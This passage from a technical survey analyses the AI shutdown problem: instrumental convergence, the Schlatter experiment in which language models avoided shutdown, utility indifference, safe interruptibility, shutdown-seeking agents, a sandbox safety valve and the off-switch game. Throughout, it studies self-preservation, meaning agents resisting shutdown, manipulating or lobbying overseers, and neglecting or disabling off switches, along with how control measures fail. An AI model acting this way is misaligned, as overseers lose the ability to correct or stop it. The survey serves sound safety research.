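The theorem holds in both cases, since goals that favor avoiding shutdown still outnumber goals that favor accepting it by $n$ to 1. A 90% chance of shutdown also leaves considerable risk. If ten agents learn their goals independently and each has a 90% chance of accepting shutdown, the chance that at least one avoids it is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

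### Would training favour some goals so strongly?

Thorstad's first objection implies that learning can produce very uneven odds, which makes a factor of 891 less implausible than it sounds. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. If every reward function that fits your past behaviour were equally likely, your chance of walking away would be at most one half, and would fall as the number of bad options grew. In fact, you would probably walk away, because you have learned about theft from other cases. Thorstad argues that neural networks also learn to represent relevant features of situations. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour them in unfamiliar states.

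An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, suggests that training has uneven results. They asked thirteen language models to solve maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The large effect of a single instruction fits Thorstad's view that models generalise from what they have learned, although Grok 4 mostly disregarded the instruction.

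Generalising from similar cases doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal. The CoinRun agent also generalised, but from the position of the coin. Thorstad accepts that generalisation to new situations is imperfect, and that there may be good reason to worry if current training includes few shutdown requests. But that worry is about what the training data contain, and the theorem provides no evidence about their contents. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tries to gather evidence from training itself. It treats instrumental convergence as a conditional claim, and uses a judge model to score language models' answers for signs of it on six kinds of task.

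The second objection, from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is that facts about permuted values are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so the count is relevant to its behaviour only if the agent could easily have had the permuted values instead.

Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values produces a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first person was lucky not to turn out that way. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes. Helping has the highest value in only six of them, but that doesn't make the person any more likely to commit a crime.

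This objection is strongest against counts over all reward functions. Krakovna and Kramár share the concern behind it, and they restrict the count because training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible rewards. If an agent's training included choices between helping and robbing people, and it always helped, the goal set excludes any reward function that makes robbery optimal in those situations. In states the agent has never visited, its behaviour again depends on how it generalises.

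Krakovna and Kramár describe the uniform draw as a simplifying assumption and offer little direct argument for it. The best case for it is that every goal in the set fits the agent's behaviour in training, so that behaviour gives us no reason to think one goal more likely than another. Tarsney defends a similar symmetry by arguing that someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another. Tarsney also describes how such a default tendency could support concern about real agents. If intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals, and it is hard to verify before deployment that training has instilled the right ones, we shouldn't be extremely confident that training has removed the tendency.

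The argument from ignorance is reasonable for an agent we know almost nothing about. It weakens as we learn how a particular kind of network generalises, and we already know something about how current language models generalise. That evidence isn't always reassuring about shutdown, as Grok 4's results show, but it is better evidence about such a model than a count of reward functions.

### Random desires produce biases, not guarantees

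Even if an agent's desires really were a random draw, the consequences might be modest. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants this assumption for the sake of argument and investigates which choices it makes more likely. Gallow calls a choice among $n$ options convergent if its probability is above $1/n$, which may be far below one half. This is a weak standard, and Gallow finds only three biases that meet it:

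- towards choices that leave less to chance
- towards preserving the agent's current desires
- towards choices that allow more choices later

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technological innovation or acquiring resources. A bias towards having more choices later can favour survival in a particular decision, as it does in the five-state example, where ON leads to a further choice and OFF doesn't. But this is only a bias, because whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them.

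The bias against gambles can be weak. Suppose an agent can have outcome W for certain, have X for certain, or flip a coin between Y and Z, and the four utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The coin flip is best with probability 7/24, or about 29%, while W and X are each best with probability about 35%. The average of two random utilities is less likely to be extreme than a single one, so it is less likely to be the highest of the three. If the choice were only between W and the coin flip, each would be best half the time.

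Two of these biases work against each other for plans that seek power. When an early action opens up more choices, more plans begin with it, so one of those plans is more likely to be best. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which makes them less likely to be best. Gallow doesn't know which effect is larger in a given decision.

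## Agents made indifferent to interruption

Counting goals is useful when nobody has chosen an agent's goal with shutdown in mind. A designer who can choose the goal can instead compensate the agent for shutting down. *Utility indifference* adds a correction to the agent's utility so that it expects as much from shutdown as from continuing. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong adapted the idea from his earlier work to agents whose utility function changes. Soares and colleagues analysed a version with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again.

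Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from continuing and 3 from shutting down. If the probability of a press is $p$, its expected utility is $10 - 7p$, so it would sacrifice up to 3.5 units of utility to reduce $p$ from 1/2 to 0. If shutting down gave it 15, it would instead sacrifice utility to cause a press. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose to convince its programmers to shut it down.

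The correction depends on the agent's first action, $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

Here $U_N$ is the agent's normal utility and $U_S$ is a utility function that rewards shutting down. In the example $f = 10 - 3 = 7$, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, regardless of $p$. Preventing the press would lower the value of continuing by 0.01, to 9.99. The correction would then bring the value of shutdown to 9.99 as well, so the agent doesn't prevent the press. It still shuts down after a press, because adding 7 to every option at that point doesn't change which is best.

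The correction must change whenever the value of continuing changes. If the agent wins a lottery that makes continuing worth 1,000, the correction must rise to 997, or the agent again has a reason to resist. (Thornley's alternative, an agent that lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths, is meant to avoid such exact balancing.) The point at which the expected value is measured also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that gives the agent the value it would expect once it has reached the state where the button works. If that value is 6 and a route around the button is worth 8, the agent is indifferent to the press itself but takes the other route.

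### Why the agent neglects the button

Suppose the agent can give up 0.01 utility to keep the button working. If it doesn't, pressing the button will leave some machinery running, an outcome with a $U_S$ value of −1,000.

| First action | Continuing | Shutdown before correction | Correction | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the button | 9.99 | 3 | 6.99 | 9.99 |
| Neglect it | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

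The agent neglects the button, however bad the failure would be, because the correction compensates it for the damage. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site and won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop on command. Unlike an agent that defers because it is unsure what people want, this agent expects nothing useful from the button being pressed.

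The correction has a subtler problem because it uses the value of continuing *given that nobody presses the button*. Suppose the agent's normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button is then left unpressed only after heads, so the value of continuing given no press is 10, and the correction raises the value of shutdown to 10 too. The agent therefore rates building the arm twice as highly as watching, although the arm has no effect on the coin. By the same reasoning, the agent would remove a mechanism that pressed the button after good news.

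The four conditions for corrigibility therefore come out as follows:

| Condition | Under utility indifference |
|---|---|
| Tolerate correction and shutdown | Met in a minimal form: the agent obeys a press and pays nothing merely to make one less likely, but it has no reason to assist |
| Don't manipulate or deceive | Not met in general: the agent can gain by arranging for presses to follow bad news |
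| Repair safety measures | Not met |
| Preserve the ability to shut it down | Not met |

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, address manipulation by basing rewards on events whose probability the agent can't influence. In their example, a robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert, and later earns a reward for serving drinks to people who wear them. Its expected reward is about 0.50 if it assigns wristbands by apparent age, but 0.99 if it gives one to everybody. The remedy is to base the reward on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification.

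This works less well for a shutdown button, since people want the agent to respond to the actual press rather than a hypothetical one. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer another construction for such cases. They also note that a correction like $f$ is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They treat indifference as only a step towards corrigibility.

### How interruptions affect learning

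Utility indifference assumes that the agent can already predict the consequences of its actions. Interrupting a learning agent raises a different issue because it changes the experience the agent learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it receives no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, which gives the robot an incentive to stay indoors even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

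Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. When interrupted, the agent follows an *interruption policy*, such as stopping, and its experience looks as if it had chosen those actions itself. Whether this removes the bias depends on the learning algorithm.

Many algorithms store a number $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move this estimate part of the way towards a target. An *on-policy* algorithm estimates the value of the policy that the agent is actually following, while an *off-policy* algorithm can estimate the value of one policy while the agent follows another. Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. If the agent receives reward $r$ and moves to $s'$, their targets are:

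$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

In Sarsa's target, $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. An interruption that determines this action affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

The following environment is adapted from Orseau and Armstrong, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and rewards for actions in brackets:

```
s1 --b (0.9)--> s1
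s1 --a (1)----> s2
s2 --a (1)----> s1
s2 --b (0)----> s1     (interruptions force this action)
```

Without interruptions, the best policy always takes a, so each state is worth 2. Taking b is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 in s1 and 1 in s2.

Suppose the estimates start at these values, the agent takes a in s1, and an interruption then forces b in s2. Q-learning's target for a in s1 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so its estimate doesn't change. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interruptions occur on half the visits to s2, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, which is below the 1.9 for b. A Sarsa agent therefore learns to choose b in s1, which keeps it out of s2, where the interruptions occur. Its estimates settle at 1.7 for a and 1.8 for b.

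Sarsa needs only a small change. In its target, Orseau and Armstrong replace the action the agent took with one drawn from the policy it would have followed without the interruption.

### The theorem and its conditions

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, its policy becomes as good as the optimal policy for a world without further interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property, with probability 1, under these conditions:

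- The MDP is finite, its rewards are bounded, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares don't (as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on).
- The agent explores less and less, so that it eventually takes the action it thinks best, but it still tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions.
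- The probability that a press takes effect rises to 1.

The last two conditions are hard to satisfy together, because an agent that always obeys can't explore the places where people interrupt it. Under one schedule that satisfies both, the agent explores with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits to a state and obeys a press there with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance that it explores without interruption is then at least $1/\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1/n$. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is infinite, which guarantees that the agent never stops exploring.

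On this schedule, the agent obeys 90% of presses after 100 visits to a state and 99% after 10,000. Early in training it ignores many of them, which would be a serious drawback if the first accident could be fatal. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, so it covers pauses and detours but not permanent shutdown, which is an absorbing state that the agent can't leave.

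Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker guarantee, about performance averaged over time, to an idealised agent that can learn any computable deterministic environment. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible.

### Learning without bias and having no reason to resist

Guaranteeing that interruptions don't distort learning doesn't guarantee that the agent has no reason to prevent them. In the same environment, an agent that knows interruptions occur on half its visits to s2 and plans for them will avoid s2, because always choosing b is worth 1.8 and always choosing a is worth less than 1.75. With the same reward function, Q-learning doesn't avoid s2, but only because its update rule leaves the interruptions out.

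The guarantee also depends on how people interrupt the agent. If a human physically carries the warehouse robot indoors, the interruption is part of the environment's transitions, so Q-learning takes it into account. If the robot could block the human by giving up 0.1 in reward, a protected trip outside would yield 0.9, compared with 0.5 for an unprotected trip and 0.6 for sorting boxes, so a Q-learner would learn to block the human.

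Even when interruptions work as Orseau and Armstrong intend, the agent acts as if none will ever happen again. It therefore has no reason to give up any reward to disable the button or to protect it. If stacking boxes on top of the button saves a step, the agent will stack them there, much as the indifferent agent neglects its button to save 0.01.

### An agent that protects its own correction

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tries to correct that neglect. Soares and colleagues place the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, whereas Holtman places the reward function inside the world, so the agent has to consider the effects of a change to it. A successor with different goals would usually score worse by the agent's current reward function, so the agent has a reason to preserve that function, including the part that governs shutdown.

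Holtman's simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. People press the button after step 6 unless the agent diverts some production into lobbying. Without a correction to its rewards, the agent lobbies for delay, and if its lobbying is effective enough, people never press the button. Raising the reward for an electric car to exactly 2 after the press removes the incentive to lobby. At 1.5 the agent lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. When Holtman instead has the agent compute the correction itself at the moment of the press, it doesn't lobby at any of the lobbying strengths tested.

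A further term subtracts 10,000 whenever the agent could no longer achieve some minimum value after a press. In the earlier example, neglecting the button would then make continuing worth −9,990, so the agent would give up 0.01 for maintenance. In the factory, the agent gives up one car to protect equipment it will need only after the press.

The main objection to these results is that they depend on a fairly cooperative world. Holtman's proof assumes that one of the agent's best actions always leaves its reward function intact. In one simulation, an outsider offers free petrol cars if the agent deletes its correction, and the agent accepts an offer of six. Holtman responds by penalising any change to the reward function, after which the agent deletes the correction only if offered about 5,000 cars. But too large a penalty could make the agent devote excessive resources to guarding against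 unlikely hazards, or give in to threats that are barely credible.

The correction also fails to cancel any separate reason to touch the button. If pressing or disabling it happens to raise car production by 1%, the agent does one or the other. Holtman proposes to build the button so that tampering uses up substantial resources. Some waste remains even when everything works, because the agent plans as if the press will never come. In one run it upgrades the petrol line just before the press and never uses the upgrade. (Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance.)

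Holtman acknowledges that an agent can satisfy all the formal requirements and still lobby for other reasons. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) therefore claims only that a safety layer of this kind partially, and sometimes fully, suppresses the incentive to manipulate people.

### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's only final goal instead of balancing it against other goals. To get useful work from the agent, people put shutdown out of its reach and shut it down in return for completing tasks. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break its codes. If the agent learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts down, so the goal acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability. Goldstein and Robinson also think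 this goal is easier to train than a precisely weighted mixture of goals, since designers can reward the agent for pressing a button.

Soares and colleagues objected that if the value of shutdown is set too high, the agent may manipulate or frighten people into shutting it down. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Reaching it through ten steps of honest work is worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, while provoking people into it in two steps is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

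Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour less rewarding, perhaps by shutting the agent down slowly while leaving it too little computing power to cause trouble. If this delays shutdown by 20 steps, provocation is worth only $0.9^{22} \approx 0.10$. They add that a failed design ends with the agent switched off, so people can adjust the environment and try again. This argument is convincing for their example of an agent that produces disturbing pictures instead of cute ones, but much less so if the quickest way to provoke a shutdown is to do something irreversible. Goldstein and Robinson also accept that the agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it may not be corrigible in the wider sense.

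### The shutdown safety valve

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the tripwire idea. The system's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to be useful if it can't. It runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability can escape it and reach a simple shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. For instance, if the worry is unrestricted web access, a single visit to a particular website could open the inner sandbox.

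Conitzer describes a system by a vector of capabilities, with one number for each ability, and states four assumptions. For every dangerous vector $\vec{c}$, there is a vector $\vec{a}$, lower in every component, such that:

- Any system with capabilities of at least $\vec{a}$ can escape the inner sandbox.
- Before trying anything more powerful, people will fully evaluate some system $\vec{b}$ that lies between $\vec{a}$ and $\vec{c}$.
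- That system will immediately escape and press the button.
- People will then immediately stop building stronger systems.

It follows that nobody builds a dangerous system. If someone did build $\vec{c}$, they would already have evaluated $\vec{b}$, which would have shut itself down, and development would have stopped. Suppose there is only one ability, and that level 5 is enough to escape and level 8 is dangerous. A system at level 6 shuts itself down, which warns the developers, but developers who jump from level 4 to level 9 never get that warning.

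The result depends almost entirely on its assumptions, as Conitzer admits, and the proof is meant to show how much has to go right. The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because a company whose system keeps shutting down will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns stop. Conitzer also worries that people could come to depend on a system that works for years and then reaches the button. A partial solution is to use escape puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves. Conitzer recommends the valve as a failsafe alongside other safety methods, though even in that role it could do harm, for example if the system created other AI systems to ensure its own shutdown.

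## The off-switch game and the value of information

Utility indifference and shutdown-seeking both work by changing how much the agent values shutdown. An agent might also leave its off switch alone because the person who controls it knows something useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this idea as a small game, and their main result closely resembles an older theorem about why free information is worth having.

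### Why free information cannot hurt

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967 in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. The puzzle is why someone betting on a horse should use the probability of winning based on everything they know about the race rather than the one based only on the jockey, when each is correct relative to its evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the answer to a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

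Good's answer is that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. Suppose the agent can observe one of several possible results, $k$, before it picks an act, $a$. Let

$$g(k,a) = \Pr(k)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid k]$$

be the contribution of result $k$ to the expected utility of act $a$. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all results, which gives it the right-hand side below. An agent that looks first, updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best act for each result gets the left-hand side.

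$$\sum_k \max_a g(k,a) \ \ge\ \max_a \sum_k g(k,a)$$

Let $a^*$ be the best act without looking. The agent can still choose $a^*$ after any result, so the best act for that result contributes at least $g(k,a^*)$. Summing over results gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best after every result, in which case looking cannot improve the choice.

For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, doing nothing is worth 0, and the agent can learn the action's value before deciding whether to take it.

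| | Contribution if +10 | Contribution if −5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Always do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look, then choose | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Looking first is worth 2 more than acting at once.

In 1951, David Blackwell extended the comparison to two sources of information. A *garbling* of a signal is that signal with noise added, such as a message heard over a bad phone line. Anyone who has the clear signal could add the noise themselves and then act as they would on the garbled one, so the clear signal is at least as useful in every decision. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision, the other is a garbling of it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof of this converse. Pure noise is a garbling of any signal, so Good's inequality is the special case that compares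 a signal with learning nothing.

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that Good's proof needs more than free evidence. Gathering the evidence must not change the state of the world or the available options, as lighting a match to check that it is dry does. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a parasite to make him believe the opposite of whatever the evidence shows. This prisoner would do better not to look. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can also fail in strategic settings, where an agent's actions may change the probabilities of the states.

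### The game

In the off-switch game, an agent is considering an action whose utility to a human is $U$. The agent wants to maximise the human's utility, but it has only a probability distribution over $U$. The human knows $U$ but can't simply write it down for the agent. The agent moves first and has three options:

- **Act** without oversight, for instance by disabling the off switch. This is worth $U$.
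- **Wait**, which means telling the human about the plan and letting the human decide. This is worth $U$ if the human allows the action and 0 if the human switches the agent off.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action of utility $U$. The agent's incentive to wait, $\Delta$, is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of its best alternative:

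$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

A rational human allows the action if $U \ge 0$ and presses the switch otherwise. To find $\Delta$ in this case, split $U$ into its benefit, $U^+ = \max(U,0)$, and its harm, $U^- = \max(-U,0)$. Waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U^+]$, because the human blocks every harmful action. Acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U^+] - \mathbb{E}[U^-]$. So waiting beats acting by the expected harm, and it beats switching off by the expected benefit:

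$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U^+],\ \mathbb{E}[U^-]\}$$

Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the agent thinks the action might be good but might also be bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best. This is the first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the example above, the expected benefit is 6 and the expected harm is 2, so acting is worth 4, waiting is worth 6, and $\Delta = 2$.

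The incentive shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the action is worth +10 with probability $q$ and −5 otherwise, then $\Delta = \min\{10q,\ 5(1-q)\}$:

| Probability of +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.85 | 9.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

$\Delta$ is largest when acting and switching off look equally good, and it is zero when the agent is certain of the sign of $U$, even if it is uncertain of the size. For example, if the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, the agent's expected payoff is 8 whether it acts or waits, because the human would never press the switch.

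*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an assistant can book an expensive hotel or ask first. If the utility of booking is uniform between −40 and 60, booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. If it is uniform between −10 and 90, the assistant is 90% confident that booking is right, and booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. Asking is still better, as the theorem implies, but booking would be better if asking lost more than 0.5 in utility, for example through a delay.

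The result also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that without this assumption, an optimal agent sometimes avoids shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational.

### Why a random press gives no reason to wait

Suppose instead that the human allows the action with a fixed probability $p$, whatever its utility. Waiting is then worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which lies between 0 and $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and so can't exceed the better of acting and switching off. If the human flips a coin in the running example, waiting is worth 2 and acting is worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a random press of the off switch to a lightning strike, which is as likely to stop a good action as a harmful one.

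What matters is how closely the human's decisions follow the utility, and we can separate this from the cost of being overruled. Let $\mu = \mathbb{E}[U]$, and let $C$ (for "correction") be the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. If $\mu \ge 0$, that means pressing the switch, and if $\mu < 0$, it means letting the action go ahead. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)] + \text{Cov}(\pi(U), U)$. Subtracting the value of the agent's best alternative gives, for any belief,

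$$\Delta = \text{Cov}(\pi(U),\, U) - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

For the rational human in the running example, the covariance is $6 - 0.6 \times 4 = 3.6$ and the second term is $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$, so $\Delta = 3.6 - 1.6 = 2$, as before. For a random human the covariance is zero, so only the loss from the second term remains.

The covariance is also zero if the agent is certain of $U$, since a constant can't vary with anything. Such an agent will wait only if it is sure that the human will make the right choice. If it is certain that $U = 10$ and the human wrongly presses the switch 5% of the time, then $\Delta = -0.5$ and the agent acts alone. *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game* (Benavoli and colleagues, 2025) considers several other models of human error and also concludes that the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. This conclusion applies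 to agents whose only aim is to maximise the human's utility. A designer could give a certain agent a reason to accept shutdown by rewarding shutdown directly, as Goldstein and Robinson propose.

### A human who sometimes makes mistakes

People are neither perfectly rational nor random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. To cover the cases in between, they use a *noisily rational* human, who allows the action with probability

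$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

This is a Boltzmann-rational choice between the action and shutdown, with $\beta$ as the temperature, so a higher $\beta$ means more mistakes. Mistakes are most common when the action's value is close to zero. At $\beta = 1$, the human allows an action worth −1 about 27% of the time but an action worth −5 less than 1% of the time. At $\beta = 3$, these figures rise to 42% and 16%.

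Suppose also that the agent's belief about $U$ is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. *Stein's identity* then gives a simpler expression for the covariance. The normal density $p(x)$ has the derivative $p'(x) = -\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(x)$, so

$$\text{Cov}(\pi(U), U) = \int (x-\mu)\,\pi(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\sigma^2 \int \pi(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = \sigma^2 \int \pi'(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

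The last step is integration by parts, and the boundary terms vanish because $p$ falls to zero in both directions. (*Time-Reversible Bridges of Data with Machine Learning* (2024) includes a similar derivation.) The final integral is the average of $\pi'$, which gives the second theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random. The first term is what it gains because the human's decisions depend on the utility. The slope $\pi'$ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its utility rises. Because this slope is multiplied by $\sigma^2$, the agent benefits from a responsive human only to the extent that it is uncertain about the utility.

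For the noisily rational human, $\pi' = \pi(1-\pi)/\beta$. This is small if the human gives almost the same answer every time, because a predictable answer carries little information. It is also small if $\beta$ is large, because the answer then has little to do with the utility. If the human were on average *less* likely to allow better actions, the first term would be negative and the agent would never wait. (Readers who follow the printed proof should note that it swaps the cases $\mu < 0$ and $\mu \ge 0$ at one step, although the final formula is correct.)

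### The exact threshold for Gaussian beliefs

The formula for $\Delta$ contains two averages that have to be computed numerically. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, whose main subject is how agents that defer individually can stop deferring in groups, prove that the sign of $\Delta$ depends on a much simpler condition. The agent is willing to wait if and only if

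$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

and it is indifferent when the two sides are equal.

To prove this, suppose first that $\mu \ge 0$, so that the best alternative to waiting is acting. Waiting differs from acting only when the human presses the switch, so $\Delta = -\mathbb{E}[(1-\pi(U))\,U]$. Substituting the formula for $\pi$ and rearranging gives

$$\Delta = -\int \frac{x}{e^{x/2\beta}+e^{-x/2\beta}}\; e^{-x/2\beta}\,p(x)\,dx$$

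Multiplying a normal density by $e^{-x/2\beta}$ gives, up to a positive constant, another normal density with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a lower mean, $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. The fraction in front is an odd function of $x$ and is positive for positive $x$, so its average under a normal distribution has the same sign as that distribution's mean. Because of the minus sign in front of the integral, $\Delta$ is positive when $\mu$ is below $\sigma^2/2\beta$, zero when they are equal and negative when $\mu$ is above it.

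For negative $\mu$, reversing the sign of every utility swaps the roles of acting and switching off. Because $\pi(-x) = 1-\pi(x)$, this leaves $\Delta$ unchanged.

Take an agent with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, for which acting is worth 1:

| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold $\sigma^2/2\beta$ | 2 | 0.67 |
| Gain from the human's responsiveness | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Loss from being overruled | 0.35 | 0.42 |
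| $\Delta$ | +0.21 | −0.13 |
| Expected utility of the action, given a press | −0.60 | +0.30 |
| Best choice | Wait | Act |

The second-to-last row explains the result. At $\beta = 1$, a press is strong enough evidence to convince the agent that the action would do harm, so it is better off stopping. At $\beta = 3$, presses are so often mistaken that the agent would still expect the action to do good after seeing one, so it prefers not to give the human the choice.

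This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that waits must also abide by the human's answer. If it could hear the answer and then decide for itself, it would lose nothing by listening, even at $\beta = 3$, where it would act whatever the answer was. Neth makes the same distinction, noting that an agent that defers receives information but gives up the option of ignoring it. With a rational human, the agent would never want that option, so deferring is as good as hearing the answer and then deciding. With an error-prone human, the two can differ. But letting the agent ignore the answer would make the off switch a weak safeguard, because it would work only when the agent agreed with the press.

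### Beliefs that are not Gaussian

The threshold depends on a normal belief and a particular pattern of mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief. They treat an error-prone human as a rational one who sometimes has exactly the opposite utility function, and they reduce the agent's decision to five numbers:

- the probability $p$ that the action is good
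- the average utility $e_+$ of the action if it is good
- the average utility $e_-$ of the action if it is bad
- the probability $r_+$ that the human decides correctly if it is good
- the probability $r_-$ that the human decides correctly if it is bad

Waiting is then worth

$$p\,r_+\,e_+ + (1-p)(1-r_-)\,e_-$$

The first term counts the good actions that the human allows, and the second counts the bad ones that the human allows by mistake. (The statement of the theorem prints $r_-$ in place of $1-r_-$, but the proof has the correct term.)

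In the running example, waiting is worth $6r_+ - 2(1-r_-)$ and acting is worth 4, so the agent waits if $3r_+ + r_- \ge 3$. If the human is equally accurate in both cases, 75% accuracy is enough. Given the agent's belief, blocking good actions lowers the value of waiting more than allowing bad ones at the same rate, so the agent defers more readily to a careless overseer than to an overcautious one. If the human allows every good action but catches only half the bad ones, waiting is worth 5. If the human catches every bad action but blocks half the good ones, waiting is worth 3, so the agent acts without waiting.

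The five numbers are not sufficient for every pattern of mistakes, although Wängberg and colleagues present them that way. The formula is exact if the human's accuracy depends only on whether the action is good or bad. A noisily rational human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so using average accuracy would underestimate the value of waiting. The covariance formula doesn't have this problem.

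### Why designers cannot simply add uncertainty

A designer can make an agent more willing to wait, and so easier to switch off, by increasing its uncertainty, but this can lower expected utility. In the $\beta = 3$ example, raising the agent's $\sigma$ from 2 to 2.5 raises the threshold from 0.67 to 1.04, which is enough to make it wait. If 2 was the right value, waiting is worth only 0.87, compared with 1 for acting, so the change lowers expected utility by 0.13.

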